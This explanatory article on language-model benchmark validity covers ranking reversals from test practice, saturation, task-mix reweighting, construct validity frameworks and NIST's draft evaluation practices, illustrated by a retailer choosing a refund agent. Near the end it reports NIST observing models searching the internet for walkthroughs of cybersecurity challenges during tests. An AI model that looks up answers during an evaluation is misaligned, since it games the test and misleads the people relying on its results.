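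Other differences between old and new models might have produced the same pattern, so the researchers also created the gap themselves. They gave some older models practice at the test task and compared them with identical copies that had none. The practised models scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, a lead similar to that of the newer models. Further training for both groups reduced the lead to 0.6 points.

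Changing the question format produced similar evidence. ARC and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, are usually scored by checking which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. Newer models had no clear advantage under this method. When the researchers listed the four answers and asked the models to pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. When they used the continuation method on MMLU, the newer models' lead disappeared. This suggests that the newer models had become better at multiple-choice questions and did not necessarily know more.

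Giving models extra training as practice for a test can change which developer appears to be ahead. Before the extra training, the Qwen 1.5 models beat both Llama 2 and Pythia at every level of computing power, and no Pythia model did better than guessing. Afterward, none of the three families was clearly better than the others.

How much this matters depends on what the buyer will do with the model. A retailer that plans to fine-tune a model on its own refund cases should care about how models compare after training, and the unadjusted ranking may mislead it. If the retailer will use the model as it comes, prior practice matters, because a model with a lot of practice at refunds will handle them better. Practice at multiple-choice questions is less useful, because customers don't ask questions in that format.

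*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) extended the comparison to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. The average was 0.52, so, ignoring ties, two benchmarks disagreed about roughly one pair of models in four. Agreement was only slightly higher between benchmarks on the same subject, with an average of 0.55 for the two mathematics tests. In a blog post about the study, Zhang (2026) warns that a team may pick a different model using MMLU than it would using ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC.

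After Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned each model on each benchmark's own training data, the average agreement between benchmarks rose to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks disagreed on the order of about one in eight pairs of models. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The result supports Hardt's view that rankings can still hold from one test to another if all the models are prepared equally.

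However, the study may overstate how well rankings of similarly strong models carry over from one benchmark to another. Its models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and almost any test can distinguish a model from one 200 times its size. A buyer usually compares models of similar strength. The study also included no larger models and dropped six benchmarks on which fine-tuning behaved oddly, for example by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. The method requires 1,464 fine-tuned models for a table of this size, and a buyer cannot apply it to a commercial model unless the developer allows fine-tuning.

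### Leaderboards that combine many tests

Because a language model can attempt almost any task, leaderboards often combine results from many benchmarks into one ranking. Hardt's essay compares this to an election in which each benchmark is a voter. A known weakness of elections is that a candidate with no chance of winning can change who wins.

Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by their average position on three tests. Model A beats model B on the first two tests and loses to it on the third. A's average position is 1.33 and B's is 1.67, so A leads. Then two weak models join. They come last on the first two tests but finish between B and A on the third. A's positions are now first, first and fourth, for an average of 2.0. B's average is still 1.67, so B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed.

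Leaderboards that average the raw scores avoid this problem, since adding a model doesn't change the other models' scores. Their designers still have to decide how much weight each test gets, and that choice can change which model ranks first.

### When the leaders are too close to rank

Saturation makes the order of the top models close to random, whereas training models for a test can consistently put the wrong one on top.

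Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated only if its top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest score that seems achievable. They call it stagnated if the scores are indistinguishable but well below that level. If five models are stuck at 40%, for example, they may share a weakness, or many of the questions they miss may have wrong reference answers.

Their saturation index is

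S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.

Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the expected noise in the difference between them. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise, and they rate 0.7 or above as high. Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 86% on a test of 400 questions. Their formula treats the 400 questions as 20, which gives about 10 points of noise and a high index of 0.86. Using all 400 questions gives 2.3 points of noise and a low index of 0.05. A team should therefore check the size of the gap and the number of questions before it discards a benchmark because of its category.

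Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated (55% of those more than five years old, compared with 43% of those less than two years old), but the difference could be due to chance. Benchmarks with larger test sets tended to be less saturated, as expected, because more questions can separate closer scores. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to draw a conclusion. Many of the benchmarks came from developer reports that run only to November 2025, and stronger models have appeared since.

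A saturated benchmark can still rule out a model that scores far below the rest. Contamination limits even this use, because a weak model that has memorized the answers will also pass. Several coding benchmarks have had this problem.

### A different mix of requests

A ranking can also reverse if the benchmark contains a different mix of tasks from the buyer's work, even when every score is accurate, no model has been trained for the test and the leaders are far enough apart to rank.

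Suppose the refund retailer receives three types of request: simple returns, partial refunds on discounted orders, and disputes about damaged or missing goods. A model's expected success is the sum, over the types, of each type's share of requests times the model's success rate on it:

expected success = Σ (share of type × success rate on type).

A public benchmark has mostly simple returns. The retailer has fewer of them, because its website already handles many automatically.

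| Type of request | Share in benchmark | Share at retailer | Model A succeeds | Model B succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple return | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Partial refund | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Dispute | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| **Expected success, model A** | **82.5%** | **64.5%** | | |
| **Expected success, model B** | **81.0%** | **75.0%** | | |

On the benchmark, model A scores 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.825, which puts it 1.5 points ahead of model B. On the retailer's requests, it scores 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.645, which puts it 10.5 points behind. If the retailer handles 10,000 requests a month, choosing model A for its benchmark score would lead to about 1,050 more failures a month than choosing model B.

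A smaller change in the mix would also cause the reversal. Model A is 10 points better on simple returns, 15 points worse on partial refunds and 25 points worse on disputes. If partial refunds remain twice as common as disputes, as they are in the benchmark, model B takes the lead once simple returns fall from the benchmark's 70% of requests to below about 65%.

The single-skill model leaves out this case. A change of mix can reverse the order only if each model is better on at least one type. If model A had the higher success rate on all three types, it would have the higher total with any mix, because every term in its sum would be at least as large as model B's. The retailer can check for this, and recalculate the totals with its own shares as in the table, only if the benchmark's publishers report results by type and not just one number per model.

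Reweighting corrects only the mix of disputes. It assumes that a model's success rate on each kind of dispute will be the same for the retailer as on the benchmark, but the retailer's disputes may involve worse photographs or a stricter policy.

### Accuracy on the test and beyond it

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two quantities that people often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of items in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential items similar to those in the benchmark.

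The two estimates are often almost equal, but their uncertainty differs. If a model always passes the same 80 tasks in a benchmark of 100 refund tasks and always fails the other 20, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, and another run would give the same result. Its generalized accuracy is much less certain, because a different 100 tasks of the same kind might have included more or fewer that the model fails. The usual formula gives a margin of about eight points either way. Only more tasks, or extra assumptions about them, would narrow that margin. Running each task ten times would not, because the uncertainty comes from which tasks the benchmark happens to contain.

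NIST's *New Report* notes that two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A team that wants to know whether its new version passes more of these 100 tasks can use benchmark accuracy. To claim that the new version is better at this kind of task, the team needs generalized accuracy and has to accept its wider margin of error.

Keller and colleagues recommend estimating generalized accuracy with generalized linear mixed models. This standard statistical method estimates a skill for each AI model and a difficulty for each question, much like the simple model for ImageNet. With 22 language models and three benchmarks, it often gave narrower margins of error than a plain average. It requires more assumptions about the data, but an evaluator can test some of them.

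The method also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A set of the language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether logical arguments were valid. More of the variation on the table problems came from some questions being harder than others, while on the logic problems a model was more likely to get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on another. If the system reliably fails on one type of request, the retailer can send those requests to its staff, but it can't do that with failures that turn up unpredictably across all types.

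Neither quantity is the model's accuracy in a particular deployment. Generalized accuracy covers items similar to those in the benchmark, with the same mix of requests, written policy and simulated customers. If the publishers of the refund benchmark added 100,000 more such tasks, they would know very precisely that model A succeeds on 82.5% of them, but the model would still succeed on 64.5% at the retailer.

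## The case for justifying a benchmark claim by claim

Model A's 82.5% is strong evidence that it can handle the benchmark's refund tasks but weak evidence that it can handle the retailer's requests. Because one score can support some conclusions better than others, many researchers in educational and psychological testing hold that validity belongs to an interpretation of a score and not to the test itself. On this view, a team that draws three conclusions from one score has to justify each separately.

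### From school tests to machine learning

In 1955, the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences", a passage that Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) quote in *Measurement to Meaning*. For example, a college entrance exam may predict students' grades without measuring their intelligence, because grades also depend on how teachers mark.

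The psychologist Samuel Messick extended the idea to the effects of testing. *Test Validity and Rasch Measurement* summarizes his 1989 scheme, in which a tester has to justify both how people interpret a score and how they use it, considering evidence and consequences for each. The refund retailer would need evidence that the tasks measure skill with refunds and that models with higher scores make fewer errors in service. It would also have to consider the values in its interpretation, such as whether a "correct" refund is one that follows the policy or one that treats the customer fairly, and what happens to customers and staff once it relies on the score.

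Some psychologists reject this broad view. Denny Borsboom and colleagues argued in 2004 that a test is a valid measure of an attribute if differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores, and that how people use the scores is a separate question. The dispute matters less to a buyer than to a theorist, because even if a test is valid in Borsboom's sense, the buyer still needs evidence that it measures the attribute the job requires.

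Jacobs and Wallach (2019) applied these ideas to machine learning in *Measurement and Fairness*. One of their examples is software that selects US patients for programmes offering extra help with complex health problems. Its designers wanted to find the patients who would benefit most, assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs, and used the predicted cost of care to measure need. But costs also depend on access to care, so a patient who has received little treatment looks healthier than they are. When Obermeyer and colleagues studied one such model, only 18% of the patients it selected were Black, and Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not equally healthy.

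Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of construct validity, and this software fails on several. Costs reflect something other than need (content validity). The scores vary with race in a way that need does not (discriminant validity), and people with similar scores do not have similar health (predictive validity). Using the scores worsens existing inequalities (consequential validity).

The software might still pass easier checks. Its scores look plausible (face validity) because sicker people often cost more to treat, and the scores would probably agree with those of other cost-based models (convergent validity). The remaining aspect, hypothesis validity, is whether the scores support what researchers already believe about the construct.

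Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement between measures can be falsely reassuring. Models that predict reoffending may agree because they all use arrests as a proxy for crimes. Two AI benchmarks that rank models similarly may also share a flaw, so an evaluator still needs a reason to think that at least one of them measures the right thing.

### How the burden grows with the claim

Salaudeen and colleagues turned this tradition into a framework for AI evaluation. It separates five kinds of validity.

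| Kind of validity | What to ask | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the tasks cover what the claim covers? | Expert review; a map from tasks to topics |
| Criterion | Does the score match an accepted standard or predict a later result? | Correlation with a real exam or with results in use |
| Construct | Does the score reflect the ability and not something else? | Agreement with other tests of the ability; little correlation with tests of unrelated ones |
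| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | Repeated tests with other formats, users or conditions |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the score? | Interviews with those affected; impact studies |

A test can misrepresent a construct by leaving part of it out or by rewarding something else. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives an example of the second problem, in which AI help raises people's scores through superficial fluency or wordiness. τ-bench has the first problem, because it leaves out whether the agent asked for confirmation.

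Every claim needs some evidence of content and external validity, and what else it needs depends on what the claim is about. If it is about what the test measures, those two kinds may be enough. If it is about a different outcome that someone could measure directly, the most important evidence is that the score predicts that outcome. If it is about an ability that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning, the evaluator needs all five kinds of evidence, above all evidence of construct validity.

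Salaudeen and colleagues illustrate this with GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. GPQA-Diamond is a subset of it. People who held or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, even though they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on each question.

The narrowest claim is that a model with a high GPQA score can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. GPQA supports this claim fairly well, since experts wrote the questions and outsiders could not answer most of them. Some subfields may still have too many questions or too few.

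A broader claim is that the model can answer graduate-level science questions in general. This claim would cover medicine, engineering and open-ended questions, none of which GPQA contains. The evaluator could check whether models with higher GPQA scores also do better on real graduate exams, but the GPQA paper reports no such comparison.

The broadest claim is that the model reasons well. Developers do present GPQA as a test of reasoning, as Anthropic did in its 2024 announcement of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where it used the benchmark to represent graduate-level reasoning. Someone defending the claim would first have to say what reasoning consists of and show that the questions cover its main parts. They would then have to show that models that score well on GPQA also do well on other tests of reasoning, such as an interactive assessment by human experts.

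They would also have to rule out memory and specialist knowledge as the cause of high scores. The 31-point gap between experts and outsiders makes this difficult, because the outsiders were highly skilled and probably reasoned about as well as the experts. The gap therefore suggests that the questions depend heavily on specialist knowledge, which weakens the broadest claim even though the same gap supports the narrowest one.

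The claim that a model reasons well would also have to hold outside multiple-choice tests. Anyone defending it should consider what might happen if people believed it and it were false. For instance, an employer might replace staff with a model that is good only at exam questions. GPQA alone justifies the narrowest claim, but it does not justify saying that a model reasons well.

Salaudeen and colleagues call their grades for these claims subjective. They used only evidence from GPQA's original paper, so later studies could fill some of the gaps. They also recommend requiring more evidence where a mistake could do more harm. A claim about reasoning, for example, needs stronger support if the model will triage emergency patients than if it will play puzzle games.

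### What 445 benchmark papers offered

Benchmark developers are well placed to supply much of this evidence. To find out how often they do, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 articles. GPT-4o mini screened out those that did not fit the topic, leaving 522. 29 experts checked these by hand and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

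The experts answered 21 questions about each article, covering its definitions, tasks, scoring and claims.

| What the articles did | Share of 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined the construct | 78.2% |
| Chose tasks only because they were readily available | 12.3% |
| Chose tasks partly for that reason | 27.0% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Offered evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
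| Compared the benchmark with others on a similar construct | 35.2% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |

Of the definitions, 47.8% concerned constructs that researchers define in different ways or cannot define clearly, so many of them would not settle a disagreement. The 53.4% probably overstates the share of articles with strong evidence, because it includes articles that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better.

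Choosing tasks because they are readily available (convenience sampling) can distort a result in ways that are easy to miss. AIME, a mathematics competition that many evaluators reuse, does not allow calculators, so its problem writers choose numbers that are easy to work with. A model's AIME score is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles large numbers.

The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the articles, and their agreement was moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

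Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark builders should define the construct, including what they leave out, and keep other skills, such as formatting, from affecting the score. A model can know the answer and still get the format wrong, and 21.1% of the benchmarks required a specific output format. Builders should choose a representative sample of tasks and report the weaknesses of any they reuse. They should check for contamination and keep some tasks private, use statistics to compare models, and study the models' errors. They should also explain why the score supports their claim.

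The researchers applied this advice to GSM8K and judged the benchmark generally valid for grade-school mathematics. They suggest letting models answer with an expression that the scoring program calculates, so that arithmetic slips don't count as failures of reasoning. GSM8K's makers said that the problems require both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, but they did not measure how much each contributes, and a claim about logical reasoning in general would need that evidence.

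### Estimating abilities from many scores

Comparing scores across benchmarks, as Desai and colleagues did with the bias benchmark BBQ, can also provide evidence of construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis by a contributor to the review, develops a statistical method for comparing many scores at once.

Psychologists use latent factor models for this purpose. They explain many test scores by a few unobserved abilities:

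x = Lf + e.

Here x is the list of one model's scores, f is its abilities, and e is the error specific to each test. L contains the loadings, which describe how strongly each ability affects each score. For example, two mathematics benchmarks should have high loadings on the same ability, and a history quiz should have a lower loading on it.

When researchers applied this method to language models, they found one dominant ability that affected almost every score. Kearns suspected that it was largely a stand-in for size, since larger models tend to do better at most things. The thesis therefore proposes a "structured capabilities model", in which each ability *k* depends partly on size:

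fₖ = wₖ log n + uₖ.

Here, n is the number of parameters in the language model, wₖ describes how ability *k* changes with size, and uₖ is how far this model departs from what its size predicts.

Kearns also transformed the scores, because a model can get some answers right by guessing and cannot score above 100%. If x is the original score and c is the score from guessing, the transformed score is log((x − c) / (1 − x)), apart from two scaling constants. On a task with two options, a rise from 90% to 95% then counts twice as much as a rise from 70% to 75%.

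The data came from a public leaderboard and covered 4,395 open models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks such as detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them. In an ordinary factor model, one ability accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks had in common. In the structured capabilities model, three large abilities accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Roughly, the first involved counting and simple parsing, the second sarcasm and common-sense judgement, and the third several steps of reasoning.

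The thesis's own comparisons suggest that transforming the scores removed the single dominant ability, although Kearns concludes that this ability was an illusion created by ignoring size. A version that used the transformed scores but left out size split the variation in almost the same way, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The three abilities that replaced the dominant one still correlated with size. Including size did improve the measures that balance a model's fit against its complexity.

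In a second experiment, Kearns left out one task at a time, estimated abilities from the other 18, and used those estimates to predict the top fifth of scores on the missing task. The average squared error was 1.16 for the new method, 1.47 for an existing method that also combines scores, and 3.56 for a prediction from model size alone. The difference between the two methods that combine scores was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task. Both predicted far better than size alone did, which suggests that a model's pattern of scores contains useful information.

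All 19 tasks were multiple-choice and came from the same benchmark, so the experiment cannot show whether these abilities predict anything outside it. The sample may also be less varied than its size suggests. In an earlier study of the same leaderboard, Ilić and Gignac cut 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove redundant ones, whereas Kearns kept every model with complete results. The method can help test whether benchmarks measure distinct abilities, but it does not yet give a buyer a validated measure of any of those abilities.

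### Cost, disputed constructs and prediction

Gathering all this evidence takes a lot of time and work. Jacobs and Wallach acknowledge that assessing construct validity can be time-consuming, and a study that follows results in use may take so long that newer models have replaced the ones it began with. Salaudeen and colleagues reply that different groups can share the work and that a team can make a narrower claim. A developer who says only that a new version passes more of the same 100 tasks needs little further evidence. But the problem remains for claims about results in use, because a company that has no outcome data yet could not answer its question with a narrower claim.

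Another objection is that people disagree about what constructs such as reasoning and fairness mean, so no test of them can satisfy everyone. Jacobs and Wallach discuss such a dispute over COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Critics called it unfair because it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its maker called it fair because a high-risk rating meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Better measurement could not settle the dispute, because the two sides had different ideas of fairness.

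Jacobs and Wallach's answer is to say openly which meaning a test uses. The position paper *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach et al., 2025) likewise argues that researchers should separate debates about concepts from debates about measuring them. This would let people without technical training help decide what a concept should mean.

But agreeing on a definition does not supply the missing evidence. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies the framework of Salaudeen and colleagues but leaves out criterion validity, because no established measure exists for the constructs it covers. Salaudeen and colleagues also acknowledge that AI research lacks an agreed account of how abilities relate to one another and to test results. The objection therefore holds against claims such as "this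 model reasons well", but it is much weaker against the retailer's claim, because staff don't need a theory of reasoning to check whether a refund followed the company's policy.

The last objection is that a test can be useful even if nobody knows what it measures. Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen argued in 2007 that the evidence a test needs should depend on its role, and Salaudeen and colleagues agree. If a benchmark reliably predicts the outcome a buyer cares about, the buyer can use it for that purpose. This is a good argument against demanding construct validity every time, but the claim that the benchmark predicts the outcome still needs evidence.

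The predicted outcome also has to match the purpose. Software that perfectly predicted the cost of care would still choose the wrong patients if the aim was to find those with the greatest needs. For this reason, *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that predictive performance alone does not establish validity for a particular claim and use.

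A prediction can also stop working when developers change how they train their models. Suppose the retailer has found that, across 20 models, those with higher τ²-bench scores had fewer refunds reversed. It can use the benchmark to choose among similar models without knowing why the relationship holds. But if a developer trains a new model on thousands of simulated shops, that model may score higher without having fewer refunds reversed, so the retailer will have to check the relationship again.

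## Matching a benchmark to an objective, step by step

A team has less to justify afterwards if it picks a benchmark that measures something close to what it wants to claim. Two official documents describe how to do this. NIST released a draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2), in January 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) completed its own best-practice document in July, which builds on NIST's draft and advises outside evaluators who test models with existing benchmarks.

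NIST does not appear to have finalized its draft. In early December 2026, NIST's list of updates on this work included no final version, but the list is incomplete and also omits the January draft.

The first two of the draft's nine practices are to define the evaluation objective (Practice 1.1) and to select benchmarks that meet it (Practice 1.2). The other seven cover running a test and reporting the results. Section B of the Network's document turns the first two into a sequence of steps and refers readers to NIST for more detail. It gives reasons for the steps but cites no trial showing that teams that followed them chose better benchmarks.

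The Network does not cover tests of agents, though it says many of its practices apply to them. The refund system is an agent, so the retailer can follow the steps but also needs advice on how reliably agents behave.

### State the decision

Both documents start with the purpose of the evaluation. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), summarizes a useful test from France's national institute for AI evaluation. Evaluators should know what decision their work will inform, who will make it, and which results would change what happens next. If the retailer will buy the cheapest model regardless of the scores, it has no reason to run a benchmark.

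The retailer's operations manager will choose one of the three shortlisted models, and a clear lead for one would settle the choice. The finance director will decide whether the model may pay refunds without staff approval, and will agree only if fewer than one request in 1,000 leads to a wrong payment.

The first decision depends mostly on average performance and the second on rare mistakes. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, points out that NIST's draft covers this difference in Practice 1.1, which lists measuring worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice for high-stakes decisions.

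The Network also tells evaluators to consider which kind of error matters more to the business. A company that screens job applicants may want to avoid missing strong candidates, or it may want to filter out weak ones, and these aims favour different systems. The retailer faces a similar choice with refunds. Suppose 800 of 1,000 requests are valid. One model refuses 50 valid requests and pays 10 invalid ones, while another refuses 10 valid requests and pays 50 invalid ones. Both are 94% accurate, but the first annoys more customers and the second gives away more money. The retailer should therefore ask for the two error rates separately.

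### Define the construct and what it excludes

According to NIST, many AI evaluations lack a precise statement of what they measured. The Network asks evaluators to define the construct they want to measure in terms that apply to actual cases, state what it leaves out, and measure its parts separately.

The retailer might define its construct as the share of written refund requests in English for which the agent reaches the outcome required by company policy, changes nothing else in the order records, and explains the outcome correctly. This definition leaves out phone calls, other languages, fraud and tone. The retailer may care about all of these, but it will have to test them separately or accept that it doesn't know how well the agent handles them.

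The construct includes finding the order, choosing the right rule, calculating the amount and changing the records. If the retailer scores only the final outcome, it can't distinguish an agent that understands the policy but opens the wrong order from one that can't follow the policy. A better search tool may be enough to fix the first problem, while the second may be a reason to choose another model.

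### Check that an automated benchmark suits the objective

According to Smith, NIST's draft says automated benchmarks work best for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time. They work less well when the evaluation is subjective, conditions keep changing, or a person takes part in the task. Automated benchmarks are well suited to only some of the questions the refund system raises.

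| Question | Fit with an automated benchmark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Did the right amount go to the right card? | Good | The order records have one correct final state |
| Did the agent ask for confirmation first? | Good, if the scoring program checks for it | The conversation contains the answer |
| Was the refusal tactful? | Weak | Readers will disagree |
| Can the agent resist new kinds of fraud? | Weak | Fraudsters change their methods |
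| Do staff notice wrong refunds before approving them? | Weak | The answer depends on the staff as well as the model |

The Network also treats open-ended tasks as suitable for automated evaluation if a grader, often another language model, follows a written set of criteria (a rubric). For example, the retailer could write a rubric for tact that catches sarcasm and blame, even if it misses subtler problems.

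The last row applies if the finance director keeps staff approval. The retailer then needs to know how well staff and model work together, which a test of the model alone can't show. A human uplift study can measure this because it compares people's performance with and without AI help. NIST published separate draft guidance on such studies in November 2026 and announced it in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) ("SI" stands for super intelligence). The draft is open for comment until February 2027.

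### Decide whether the objective is accuracy or reliability

The Princeton researchers argue that NIST's draft should treat reliability as a separate objective. Reliability is how far someone can depend on an agent, as distinct from accuracy, which is how often the agent succeeds on average. The researchers divide reliability into four dimensions. Their evidence comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a preprint by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, who tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs and calculated twelve measures of reliability.

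| Dimension | What it covers | A test for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions | Send the same request five times |
| Robustness | Whether it copes when conditions change | Reword the request, reorder the fields in the order record, or make a tool time out |
| Predictability | Whether it can tell when it is likely to fail | Ask how confident it is and compare the answers with the results |
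| Safety | How often it breaks set rules, and how serious the consequences are | Count unauthorized payments and record their size |

Two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in consistency. Suppose both average 90% on 100 tasks, but the first always passes the same 90 tasks and fails the other ten, while the second has a 90% chance of passing any task on each attempt. If each agent attempts every task five times, the first passes all five attempts on 90 tasks, and the second does so on about 59 (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

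Rabanser and colleagues tested models released between early 2024 and late 2025. Accuracy rose steadily over that period, but a combined measure of consistency, robustness and predictability improved only slightly. Agents often coped well with technical faults, such as a tool timing out, but could fail when someone reworded the same request. Most could not distinguish the tasks they would complete from those they would fail. An agent that cannot do this cannot safely decide for itself which refund requests to pass to staff.

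The researchers call these findings preliminary and note that they used few benchmarks. None of the models is from 2026, so the results may not describe current ones. The researchers also say that the four dimensions are independent of capability, which cannot be entirely true. An agent that passes every attempt is necessarily consistent, so consistency and accuracy can differ less as accuracy approaches 100%. They can still differ substantially at the 80% or 90% accuracy that many agents reach on realistic tasks.

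The Princeton researchers argue that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to act alone. The retailer can therefore base its first decision largely on accuracy if staff will check every refund, but it needs evidence of reliability for the second. To get that evidence, the researchers recommend looking for benchmarks that let evaluators repeat runs, change the inputs and surroundings, and record the agent's confidence, and that state the rules the agent must obey. τ²-bench meets at least two of these requirements, since evaluators can rerun its tasks and it has a written policy.

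### Survey the candidates

In the Network's next step, evaluators survey public benchmarks and write down what they expect each one to measure and how that relates to their objective. Evaluation software such as Inspect and Moonshot comes with many benchmarks installed, which makes the survey quicker but also makes it easy to consider only those benchmarks.

Automated search can have the same bias. *One-Eval* (2026) describes a system that turns a request in ordinary language into a list of benchmarks to run. One of its two sources is a gallery of 77 benchmarks, from which its developers removed every dataset that would not load or run without errors. The system also weighs cost and overlap when selecting benchmarks. It may therefore choose a poorer match that runs at once over a closer one that is hard to install. The developers let a person revise the selection because a poor match can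 invalidate the results.

The retailer's survey might produce three candidates. τ²-bench's retail tasks look closest to the work. GSM8K tests arithmetic, is familiar to the technical staff, and costs almost nothing to run. GPQA-Diamond appears in the suppliers' announcements, but the team drops it because nobody at the company can explain how graduate-level science relates to refunds.

### Read the test items

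For each remaining candidate, the Network tells evaluators to record what the benchmark's makers say it measures and how accurate that description is, and to read some of the items if they can. They should also note the subject, intended difficulty, format and grading method.

The retailer would learn several things from an afternoon examining τ²-bench that it could not learn from the score. Some of the 114 retail tasks are cancellations or order changes and involve no return. The customers send only text, but the retailer's disputes about damaged goods usually depend on photographs. All the tasks take place in one shop under one policy.

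Reading can also reveal errors in the answer key. The Princeton researchers found grading errors in the earlier version, τ-bench, that affected some measures more than others. An agent that confidently solves a task appears overconfident if the answer key is wrong. When the researchers limited the test to tasks they had verified, predictability scores improved for almost every agent. The retailer should therefore check the answer key before testing whether an agent can recognize its own mistakes.

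### Record how each candidate relates to the objective

The team then notes whether each benchmark measures the construct directly, is conceptually related to it, or predicts an outcome of interest. Smith reports that NIST, in its draft, likewise asks evaluators to document whether a benchmark matches the goal directly or is only a proxy.

Evaluators should do this check before they think about sample sizes because, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* explains, a more precise estimate doesn't help if performance on the benchmark does not carry over to the construct. The check may also save money by ruling out a benchmark before anyone pays to run it.

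τ²-bench measures part of the retailer's construct directly, although its mix of requests differs, which can reverse a ranking. GSM8K is only conceptually related. Neither benchmark has a known relationship with the number of refunds that staff later reverse.

### Check difficulty, baselines and size

The Network warns that a benchmark is no use for comparing models if it is too easy or too hard for them. Evaluators of the most advanced models should watch especially for saturation.

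A baseline helps people interpret a score. A model that scores 90% is close to current practice if experienced staff follow the policy correctly in 93% of the same tasks, but it makes ten times as many mistakes as they do if they manage 99%. The baseline needs enough people and tasks, because an estimate from two employees and 20 requests could easily be off by ten percentage points.

The number of items determines how small a difference the test can detect, which evaluators can calculate in advance with a power analysis. Suppose one model solves 80% of refund tasks and the retailer wants an 80% chance of detecting that another is better, using the usual 5% significance level. With 114 tasks, the second model would have to be 12 or 13 points better. Detecting a five-point difference would take about 900 tasks. These figures apply when the two models' results are independent. The retailer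 will often need fewer tasks if both models attempt the same set and tend to fail on the same ones.

τ²-bench has too few tasks to support the finance director's decision, even if a model gets a perfect score. A model that makes no wrong payments in 114 different tasks could plausibly still have a true error rate as high as 2.6% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). At 10,000 requests a month, that would be 260 wrong payments. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, the retailer would need about 3,000 representative tasks without an error.

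The Network also asks for diverse items, since items that share a peculiarity can distort the result. τ²-bench has 114 retail tasks but only one retail policy. A model might do well because that policy is clearly written, and adding another 1,000 tasks under the same policy would not reveal the problem.

### Check for contamination

The Network notes that keeping questions or answers private reduces the risk that a model has trained on them. In 2026, NIST began an evaluation programme that keeps its test data hidden from models (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*). The programme starts with models that process images as well as text, so it won't help the retailer compare agents that answer written refund requests.

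A model can also find the answers during the test. NIST calls this solution contamination and has seen models search the internet for walkthroughs of cybersecurity challenges. According to Smith, NIST's draft treats internet access as an especially important choice for this reason. The refund agent doesn't need the open web, so the retailer can turn off access during the test without making it less realistic.

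### Match the protocol to real use

The Network takes three principles for designing a protocol from NIST's draft: comparability, external validity and cost control. They can conflict.

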